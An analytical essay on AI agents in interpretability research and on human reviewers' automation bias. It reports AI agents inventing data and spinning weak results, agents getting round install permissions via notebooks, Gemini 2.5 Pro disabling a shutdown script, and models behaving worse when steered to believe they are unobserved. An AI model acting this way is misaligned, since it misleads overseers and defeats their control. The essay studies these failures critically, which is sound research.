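In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had about 34 million candidate features. One person working full time would need roughly 280 years to read them at a minute each, so Claude wrote and tested descriptions of randomly chosen features, much as GPT-4 had done for neurons. Claude 3 Opus also rated, from 0 to 3, how well the text that activated a feature matched its description.

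Human researchers did the case studies themselves. They selected features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, studied what activated them, and used them to steer the model. When they raised the bridge feature's activity to ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. Readers can find this result convincing without trusting any automated label. But the researchers chose these features because they were interesting, so the case studies are a poor guide to the other 34 million features.

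Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work needed much more human labour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used software to draw a graph of which features influenced which others while Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a single prompt. People then read the features, grouped those with related meanings by hand, and worked out what the graph showed. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". When they replaced that group's activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

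The swap is strong evidence that the group as a whole carries the identity of the state, but weaker evidence that every feature belongs in the group, since the swap could still work if one or two did something else. A mistake in the grouping could therefore easily go unnoticed, whether a researcher or an AI agent does it.

The method was also slow. Anthropic reported that a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours to understand, and that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. At three hours per attempt, each success would take about twelve hours. Human time was already limiting the work before any agent started producing results for people to read.

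A smaller Anthropic study from November 2025 had a similar division of work. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, wrote 129 questions with two possible answers and put a statement of harmful intent in front of each. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 100 to 48.1 percent. The researchers tested several explanations, including that the model had come to believe the wrong answer. They concluded that features for detecting harm interact with a "refusal" feature to turn attention away from the correct option. Steering against that single feature raised accuracy to 93 percent.

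An accuracy of 48.1 percent is about what guessing between two options would give. A model that knew the right answer and reliably chose the wrong one would score close to zero, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the model had a strategy of misleading the user. The researchers presented the work as preliminary.

### Goodfire's agent, Scribe

Goodfire went further in 2025 by giving whole experiments to an agent code-named Scribe. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of this work, with unusual frankness about what went wrong.

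In an early test, the researchers gave Scribe some example code, an SAE for Evo 2 (a model trained on DNA sequences) and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*. They asked it to "find interesting SAE features" related to known biology. One of the features it returned, number 2812, is active on stretches of the genome that code for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already found this feature and included it in the Evo 2 preprint, and were surprised to see it again.

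Scribe found a feature that a preprint had already described, which is decent evidence that an agent can turn a vague request into a sensible search and recognise a good result. The training data for Scribe's language model may have included a description of the feature, but anyone can rerun the search to check whether the feature behaves as reported. The match covers only one feature, and Goodfire doesn't report how many of Scribe's other finds held up.

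Scribe did useful work on other kinds of model too. It found a direction in the weights of an image-recognition model that could help remove unwanted memorisation. Given a short description of the method, it steered an image generator by subtracting the activity for frowning faces from the activity for smiling ones. It also looked for the neurons that let GPT-2 produce the digits of pi.

Goodfire found that agents were surprisingly good at proposing follow-up experiments once they had some initial results. They also knew things that the researchers might not. For example, Evo 2 behaves differently when it reads the DNA triplets TAA, TAG and TGA. An agent immediately recognises these as the three stop codons, which mark where a protein ends, but a machine-learning specialist might not. In such cases, having only people propose hypotheses could make the research worse.

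#### Shortcuts, spin and bugs

Scribe's errors were mostly biased towards reporting success. When a bug or missing file blocked an experiment, an agent sometimes generated synthetic data and carried on. For example, when it couldn't download a dataset, it drew a figure with the trend it expected the data to show.

It also made negative results sound positive. Goodfire's example is an agent that described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". F1 combines precision *P* (the share of the items a classifier flags that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of the true items that it finds):

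F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If half of the items are true, a classifier that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67, so a score of 0.5 is worse than flagging everything. But if only one item in a hundred is true, flagging everything scores about 0.02, and 0.5 would be impressive. A reader can't tell whether the agent's phrase is right without knowing how common the true items are.

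Agents also built their reports around the one input in a hundred that worked. With that many inputs, a false hypothesis could easily pass on one by chance.

The third habit, which Goodfire calls "eureka"-ing, was to treat a bug as a breakthrough. An agent would make a coding error, get 100 percent accuracy, and accept the result. An experienced researcher who sees a perfect score usually looks for data leakage. Goodfire describes this scepticism as tacit knowledge that researchers build over years and can't easily write into instructions.

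Human researchers do these things too, though perhaps they invent data less casually. Goodfire gives examples but no rates, so it is unclear whether Scribe did them more often than a junior researcher would. Scribe ran code fairly well but was bad at judging what a result meant and whether an experiment had finished, so those judgments need the closest checking.

#### Critic agents

Goodfire responded by having other models look for the errors in one of three setups. In the first, a critic model reads the finished experiment and lists its flaws. In the second, the critic watches the agent work and steps in when the agent tries a shortcut. In the third, researchers chat separately with a critic while an experiment is running. In one of these chats, GPT-5 read the transcript of an experiment by Claude Sonnet 4 and found a mistake in the code.

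Using a model from a different developer as the critic is sensible because it is less likely to miss the same errors as the agent. But Goodfire doesn't report how many errors its critics caught or missed. A critic that reliably detects invented data might still fail to flag a poorly chosen comparison.

Goodfire also set up Scribe to write its experiments in notebooks, files that keep code, results and comments together. This made its work much easier to review than a folder of scripts with names like "run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py". But when permission settings stopped agents from installing software through the usual command line, some of them noticed that they could install it through the notebook.

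#### Why human validation became the bottleneck

Research agents usually have no equivalent of the test suite a software agent can run to check its code, so someone has to read the result and decide whether to believe it. Goodfire could run many agents in parallel, but its researchers could not read any faster. Tan also said in his 2025 talk that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting them.

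The human reviewers in Bai and colleagues' study took 2.2 hours per output. At that rate, one reviewer can check fewer than four outputs in an eight-hour day. If ten agents each finished two experiments a day, the backlog would grow by about 16 results daily. A critic agent reduces the backlog only if researchers leave some of its verdicts unchecked.

Goodfire argues that a pile of unreviewed experiments does less harm than a pile of unreviewed code. Unreviewed code becomes part of a program that people then can't understand, whereas an unreviewed experiment doesn't stop anyone from working on a related question. This is right as long as nobody builds on the experiment. But Goodfire also recommends launching a batch of follow-ups straight after a successful first result. If a bug produced that result, the follow-ups will share the bug but may look like independent support. Reviewing the first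 result before starting the others would take a couple of hours and remove most of the problem.

Goodfire also counts several agents reaching the same conclusion as replication. This protects against a one-off coding error, but not one that the agents share.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a safety problem, choosing a "proxy task" that gives measurable feedback on it, and trying the simplest methods first.

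The team had learned this partly from its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It judged progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed a network's activity for a given number of active features. Those numbers improved, but the researchers didn't know how much the improvements mattered, and SAEs later disappointed on practical tasks such as building classifiers that work on new kinds of data. An agent told to improve the same numbers would presumably have done so faster, but its effort would have been wasted too.

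The proxy tasks should suit agents better. One example is predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, since anyone can check the prediction by making the change. The team lists agents that carry out investigations among the field's real achievements, and "teaching agents to do interpretability" among its promising areas.

In a short section on automation in a companion post, Google DeepMind argued that researchers must automate interpretability to keep up as models grow, and should learn how now in case AI research speeds up greatly. The team expected AI to take over many labour-intensive tasks but was "not yet sure exactly where". It was most interested in agents that use interpretability tools and in models trained to describe another model's activity in words. It also suggested using investigator agents on behaviour that a monitor had flagged, since they would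 be too expensive to run all the time but cheaper than a human investigation.

The team was already using language models to grade transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. The graders found signs that Gemini suspected it was being tested, along with outbursts of apparent frustration, including "My trust in reality is fading". People can easily check these findings, but they can't easily tell whether the graders missed anything.

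By contrast, human researchers did the investigating in the team's study of shutdown resistance. While working through a list of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This is strong evidence that confusion explained the behaviour in this model and setting. The evaluation group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change.

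#### Exploration without a score

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, five people at the time, worked more loosely. According to Google DeepMind, the team follows its curiosity with whatever tools are available and uses measurable tasks mainly to confirm a finding at the end. One of the team's projects began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards thinking it was in real use rather than a test. With the steering, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests rose from 0 percent to about 8 percent.

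An agent told to maximise a score would have been a bad choice for this project. Many steering directions stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. A search for the direction that produced the most misbehaviour might have found one that simply makes models misbehave, which would reveal nothing about what Sonnet 4.5 does when it thinks nobody is testing it. Google DeepMind notes the same danger but doubts that it explains the result. Someone had to decide what the steering should change, without optimising for the amount of misbehaviour it produced.

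One commenter on the post doubted that research should be planned around its expected impact, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to work that way. The team concedes that undirected curiosity has sometimes been very productive, and its members disagree about how much of their research should be undirected. If laboratories increasingly give agents the projects with measurable goals, undirected projects will make up a larger share of human researchers' work.

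### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim for a full understanding of networks and now focuses more on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes investigating real misbehaviour, such as the July incident.

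The update moves towards work that is much harder to delegate to AI agents than labelling features. Investigations often depend on judging what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and Lindsey wants the explanations to be clear enough for the public.

Simple methods may also stop working. Google DeepMind solved its shutdown puzzle by reading what Gemini had written, which an agent could probably have done. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If reading a model's output no longer works, investigators will depend more on white-box tools, which gave the agent in AuditBench little help on the hardest models.

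### Cammarata's essay

Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project to label neurons and now works at Goodfire, made the most optimistic case for understanding networks in detail. Researchers had long thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which they call superposition, and that separating these concepts therefore requires tools like SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was mostly a misreading.

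Cammarata's main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. When he and others first studied it, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. After he retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of them were easy to interpret. He also revisited a famous circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took it as a case of superposition, but he now thinks it was ordinary generalisation, and he knows of no second published circuit of that kind. If he is right, some of the most experienced people in the field misread a result and most of the others believed them, so comparisons of agents with a human standard should allow for human error.

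The essay estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activity and one for negative. OpenAI's project had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

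Cammarata argues that if single neurons are meaningful, researchers can study the network directly, propose explanations, and use agents to "run experiments at agentic scale" to test them. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons. A person would need around 13 working years to look at each for one minute, and testing an explanation takes much longer. So even if Cammarata is right, people could check only a small part of the work.

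The jump from 1.7 to 90 percent doesn't measure how much agents or better tools have helped, because the two figures come from different models and different definitions of success. Cammarata warns that his figure depends on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one job. Annotators in a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues also found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. The 90 percent would be much more informative if an audit mixed random directions in with the real neurons without telling the judges which were which.

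One of his examples shows how an automated tool can mislead in the opposite direction. A neuron for the *Titanic* was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear. The tool missed this because it analyzed only earlier text, so the neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions.

#### The critics

*MIT Technology Review* interviewed Cammarata the day after the essay began to spread widely in October 2026. According to a summary of that coverage, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent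 of the inner workings of the best models.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because they count different things. Cammarata counts neurons that respond to something recognisable. Knowing that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* doesn't explain how the model uses that information together with a million other neurons. So far, neurons' labels have also been a poor guide to their effects. Cammarata accepts that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken his claims too far.

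Potts's objection is fair to the essay as it stands, since Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and has promised a technical paper. It is less fair to the InceptionV1 result, which other people can test by retraining the network. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the essay being right, though that doesn't make it wrong. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

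### Measures of AI-led research

Individual studies can't show how much of a laboratory's work AI does overall. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't either, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published some of that evidence in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how computing power is allocated.

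Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, according to Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the same figure and explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The share of work that Claude led had been below 1 percent in February. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, and it did none of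 the work with full autonomy.

A rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is too large to be only noise, but the exact level is uncertain. Claude itself graded Claude's contribution, mostly from written records, which may capture an agent's work more fully than a meeting in which people changed a project's direction. The measure also covers AI development in general, so the share for interpretability could be far higher or lower.

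The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude's share of Anthropic's code at 80 percent. Claude could write that much of the code while leading only a quarter of the tasks, because someone else may have decided what the code should do. Reports that give only the share of code make research look more automated than it is.

Anthropic faced the validation bottleneck on a much larger scale than Goodfire when overseeing agents. In August, its real-time monitor blocked about 20,000 of more than a billion agent decisions (roughly 0.002 percent). A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. These monitors look for dangerous actions, not research errors such as misreading a patching experiment.

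#### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks.

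METR's finding applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear test of success. Explaining a network often has no such test. The finding is good evidence that AI speeds up the research that produces more capable models, but it provides little evidence about whether AI produces more reliable explanations of them. It also gives some support to Google DeepMind's worry that interpretability research will have to speed up just to keep pace with capabilities research.

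Outsiders also can't fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR had the right, however, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

### Who did what, and what the accounts leave out

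The table below collects the individual studies. "People" marks steps credited to the human authors, who may well have used a coding assistant without mentioning it.

| Study | Question | Hypotheses | Test design | Running tests | Labels | Reading the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet features, 2024 | People | People | People | People | AI at scale, people for case studies | People, with AI ratings |
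| Circuit tracing, 2025 | People | People | People | People, with graphs drawn by software | People | People |
| Scribe on Evo 2, 2025 (Goodfire) | People | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI, then people |
| Harmful-intent questions, 2025 (Goel and colleagues) | People | People | People | People | Unspecified in the summary | People |
| Shutdown resistance, 2025 (Google DeepMind) | People | People, from the model's written reasoning | People | People | None needed | People |
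| Gemini 3 Pro transcripts, 2025 (Google DeepMind) | People | People and AI | People | AI | AI | People |
| Qwen3-32B audit, 2026 (Cammarata) | People | Unspecified in the summary | Unspecified in the summary | Unspecified in the summary | Unspecified in the summary | People |

People chose the question in every row, even for Scribe, which was given extremely open instructions. They also made the final judgment on the results. AI took over labelling first, because there were too many features for people to label, and only Scribe took over the design of the tests. The rows cover a handful of studies that laboratories chose to describe, so they can't show how common each arrangement was. They also don't show that the choices were good, since a laboratory may have people do a task out of habit.

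The blank steps matter because readers need to know what to check. Goel and colleagues found that steering against the "refusal" feature restores accuracy, which is true whatever the feature is called, but the explanation that the model is *refusing* depends on the label. A reader who knew that a language model had written the label would want to see counterexamples, while one who knew that a researcher had spent a day on it might want fewer.

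Incomplete reporting of failed delegations is an even larger gap. A laboratory that delegates 40 tasks to agents and succeeds with 10 has a success rate of 25 percent. If it writes about only eight of the successes and three of the failures, readers will see a rate of 73 percent. Goodfire's account is the most useful of these because it describes failures, but it doesn't give the number of attempts. None of the accounts includes the hours that people spent writing instructions, repairing code or repeating an agent's work. A log of every delegated task, with the reason for each one that people took back, would supply most of this missing information.

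## Experiments on people who review machine output

People made the final judgement in all of the laboratory studies above, although Goodfire's agents were already producing results faster than its researchers could read them. That judgement protects a finding only if people notice the errors. The examples with the earlier formula used assumed values for *c*, the chance that a checker catches an error. Medical researchers and psychologists have measured something close to *c*, mostly in doctors.

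### Automation bias and justified reliance

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by accepting an agent's claim that a head attends more to "x" tokens when the head actually spreads its attention evenly. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, for example by not looking for a 27th head after an agent reports a circuit of 26.

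In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means watching a machine too little. Psychologists had usually studied the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey explained both as problems of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A researcher who reads agents' reports between their own experiments is in much the same position.

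Agreeing with a machine isn't a bias in itself, since a machine that is nearly always right deserves a lot of agreement. To tell the two apart, researchers can look at cases where the person and the machine first gave different answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians, who each answered 16 questions about skin disease. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Two rates describe how they used it:

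- **Adoption:** when the physician was wrong and CORA was right, how often the physician switched to CORA's answer.
- **Resistance:** when the physician was right and CORA was wrong, how often the physician kept the right answer.

The physicians adopted CORA's correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3 percent) and resisted its wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6 percent). A perfect reviewer would do both every time, while someone who always deferred would adopt all the advice, right or wrong. With CORA's help, the physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, but they gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one.

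Citations seemed to determine whether physicians deferred to CORA's wrong answers. Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. But the physicians themselves judged which citations were supportive, and those already half persuaded may have read them generously. Researchers would have to add and remove citations at random to show that they cause the deference.

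### Doctors who saw wrong advice

The best-known imaging experiment is by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, who had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

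| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The table overstates the harm of wrong suggestions because it compares them with correct suggestions rather than with no suggestions. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated 60 percent correctly, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points, not 60.

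A trial with language models has the same limitation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

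The effect of a single wrong recommendation was probably larger. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The errors still affected physicians who had been trained, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

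A low overall rate of automation bias may mean only that the machine was rarely wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before they saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. But the 560 include all the assessments where this could not happen, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Chanda and colleagues' physicians gave in to wrong advice in 35 percent of the decisions where it was possible, but in 17 of 736 decisions overall, or 2.3 percent.

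*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model. Cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 percent of AMIE's responses, and they usually caught them when they supervised the model. Cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. However, the cardiologists described many of the hallucinations as mild, such as assuming a patient's sex, and the 6.5 percent figure leaves out any hallucinations they missed.

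Reviewers can also reject correct work. The earlier formula assumed that they never do, but in Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians rejected correct advice in more than a third of the cases where they needed it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. When an AI is already more accurate than its reviewers, giving them the final decision may make the results less reliable.

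### Data scientists and interpretability tools

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) is the closest study of technical experts. The researchers tested two tools that show how much each input contributes to a model's prediction, such as how much a person's age raises their predicted income. The models were much simpler than a language model. Eleven data scientists each received a dataset, a trained model, one of the tools, and questions designed to bring out six common problems.

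Kaur and colleagues had built most of these problems into the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. One participant saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another ran extra tests, took them as confirmation and gave the highest confidence ratings. On average the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

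Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them nonsensical charts, with the least important inputs labelled as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did. But few people in either group said they were suspicious, and the false charts did not significantly change how ready participants thought the model was for deployment. More experienced participants accepted the false charts less often.

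This is good evidence that technical training doesn't stop people from accepting a plausible chart. It doesn't measure how much the tools misled them, because no group looked for the problems without a tool. Unlike an agent's report, the tools' output also contained no prose or argument for a conclusion.

Studies of people judging explanations of network components have mostly used non-specialists. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants looked at images that activated two SAE features, one for leafless branches and one for water. They named each feature and predicted its activity on other images, which took 25 minutes on average for the two features. Participants worked with their own labels, so the study didn't test whether they could catch a wrong label from an AI.

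Oikarinen and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each image showed the concept named in a label, then compared the answers with the neuron's activity. The workers were wrong about 13 percent of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". This error rate is a serious problem for rare concepts. Suppose ten images in 1,000 show a lizard. A worker would correctly mark about nine of them and wrongly mark about 129 others, so only 6 percent of the marks would be right. Taking the majority view of three independent workers would raise this to about 17 percent. The researchers reduced the problem by choosing more informative images and weighing the workers' answers against how likely the concept was to appear.

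No published experiment seems to have tested how well interpretability researchers catch errors in an AI's explanation of a network. The people who checked studies alongside MechEvalAgent missed some failures it found, but they weren't reviewing its verdicts.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run on networks compiled from known programs, where the right explanation is certain. An agent like HyVE would write the reports, and the organisers would pick eight sound ones and eight containing mistakes that it really made, such as a wrong description, a weak test or a missing component. They would then assign interpretability researchers at random to four groups:

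1. The first group gets the network and the tools but no report.
2. The second gets the full report.
3. The third gets the same report, but the organisers say that a colleague wrote it.
4. The fourth sees the evidence first, and the report's conclusion only after writing down its own.

The first group would provide the unaided baseline that the mammography study lacked. Comparing the second and third would separate deference to machines from deference to any well-written report. The organisers would count the wrong conclusions each group accepted and the right ones it rejected, and record the time taken. To detect a rise from 60 to 80 percent in the share of flawed reports caught, each group would need to review about 80 flawed reports, or eight for each of ten people. In practice it would need more, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

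### Bainbridge's argument

The reviewers in these experiments still do the work themselves. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes reviewers worse over time. She was writing about industrial plants, where designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

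Automated plants are hard to monitor because people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators also find it hard to take over when they are out of practice, since knowledge of how a plant behaves comes from running it and seeing the results, and fades without use. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of supervisors would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

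The argument about attention applies only partly to interpretability, because a researcher has time to stop and rerun the code, while a plant operator may have seconds to respond. But someone who reads forty reports in a week, nearly all of them sound, may still skim the one with the bug. The argument about skill fits better, because a newcomer who has only read agents' reports would have had little chance to learn to distrust perfect scores, as Goodfire's researchers have.

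Bainbridge also pointed out that if a plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it, and practice can't solve that problem. Reviewers would be in the same position with an agent that interpreted circuits better than they did. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) extends her argument to laboratories run by AI, but it is an opinion piece. Measuring the loss of skill would mean following the same researchers for years.

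### Countermeasures

Asking reviewers to predict a result before they see the AI's answer takes little effort and suits interpretability well. Before opening the report, a reviewer can write down how far the logit difference should fall if head 9.9 copies names. But both the physicians who used CORA and the pathologists answered first and still gave up correct answers, so predicting first isn't enough to prevent deference. Neither study included people who saw the AI's answer straight away, so neither shows how much predicting first helps. Predicting first does leave a record of every changed answer, so researchers can measure deference.

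Hiding the AI's conclusion altogether should work better against errors of commission, since reviewers can't defer to an answer they haven't seen. Oikarinen and colleagues do something similar by having crowd workers mark images without judging whether the label fits the neuron. But reviewers then have to redo much of the interpretation, which cancels most of the effort the AI saves on steps like working out what a knockout means. Laboratories could hide only the most important conclusions and those in a random sample of reports.

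Showing reviewers more of an AI's reasoning has often failed to help them deal with its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a model's reasoning did not undo the effect of its biased answers, although the estimates were extremely imprecise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when answers are harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably prevent this. Reviewers' preferences are also a poor guide to which conditions help them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people handled wrong predictions best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

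Reviewers may accept fewer wrong answers when they see arguments for and against an answer than when they see only arguments for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. Their figures imply that participants accepted about 53 percent of the wrong answers with no explanation, 58 percent with an argument in favour, and 47 percent with arguments for and against. Each group had 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so differences of this size could easily be chance. Even in the best groups, only 60 percent of judgements were correct, compared with 50 percent from guessing, so explanations are of little help to people who can't check an answer themselves.

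Planting known errors in the reports is the most direct way to measure *c*. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 70 percent, with a confidence interval from about 46 to 88 percent. The planted errors need to resemble the ones agents make, or the estimate will be too high. It is less clear whether planting errors also makes reviewers more careful. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Some extra distrust would probably help research reviewers, as long as they don't start rejecting sound results. The organisers can tell them afterwards which errors were planted.

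The case for showing raw data first rests mostly on common sense. Participants in Kaur and colleagues' study could explore the dataset before answering questions, but most still missed the spike at age 38. The order may matter less than giving reviewers something specific to look for, such as a value that occurs far too often or an attention head that scores equally well on sentences with no names.

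## Case histories of robot scientists and computer-assisted proofs

If human reviewers miss many of the errors in machine output, some other check may have to catch some of them. Biologists, chemists and mathematicians handed research to machines long before language models existed, and a few of them found checks that don't depend on an attentive reader.

### Adam, a robot that studied yeast

In 2009, researchers at Aberystwyth and Cambridge reported on Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about baker's yeast. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) describes Adam as the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge.

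Adam looked for the genes that encode "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believed yeast makes but had not matched to genes. The researchers supplied a logical model of yeast's metabolism, covering about 1,200 genes, and a general database of genes and proteins. A technician only had to keep the machine stocked. Adam's software picked candidate genes, and its robot arms grew yeast strains that each lacked one of them, adding chemicals that should affect growth if the gene encoded the orphan enzyme. The software then tested whether each strain grew differently from normal yeast.

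Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve that had no earlier support passed its statistical test at the 5 percent level.

Growth is indirect evidence about an enzyme, so the researchers tested one of the 13 more directly. They purified the proteins from three candidate genes and measured their activity in the laboratory. All three had the predicted activity. Only two of the three genes were among the 12 new hypotheses, because the third already had support in the literature. The University of Cambridge (2009) announcement that manual experiments had confirmed Adam's hypotheses as new and correct therefore sounds broader than the tests were. The other ten new hypotheses still rested on Adam's own experiments, but the two that the researchers confirmed by hand were among the three with the weakest statistics, which is encouraging for the rest.

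However, a statistically strong result could still be misinterpreted. Adam proposed that the gene BCY1 encodes the enzyme glutaminase. Removing the gene changed the yeast's growth, and Adam put the probability of getting so clear a result by chance below 1 in 10,000. But biologists already knew that BCY1 encodes a protein that regulates a different enzyme, which could explain the change by itself. The researchers listed the hypothesis as a possible error. Similarly, removing an attention head can affect a model's output for reasons unrelated to the head's proposed role.

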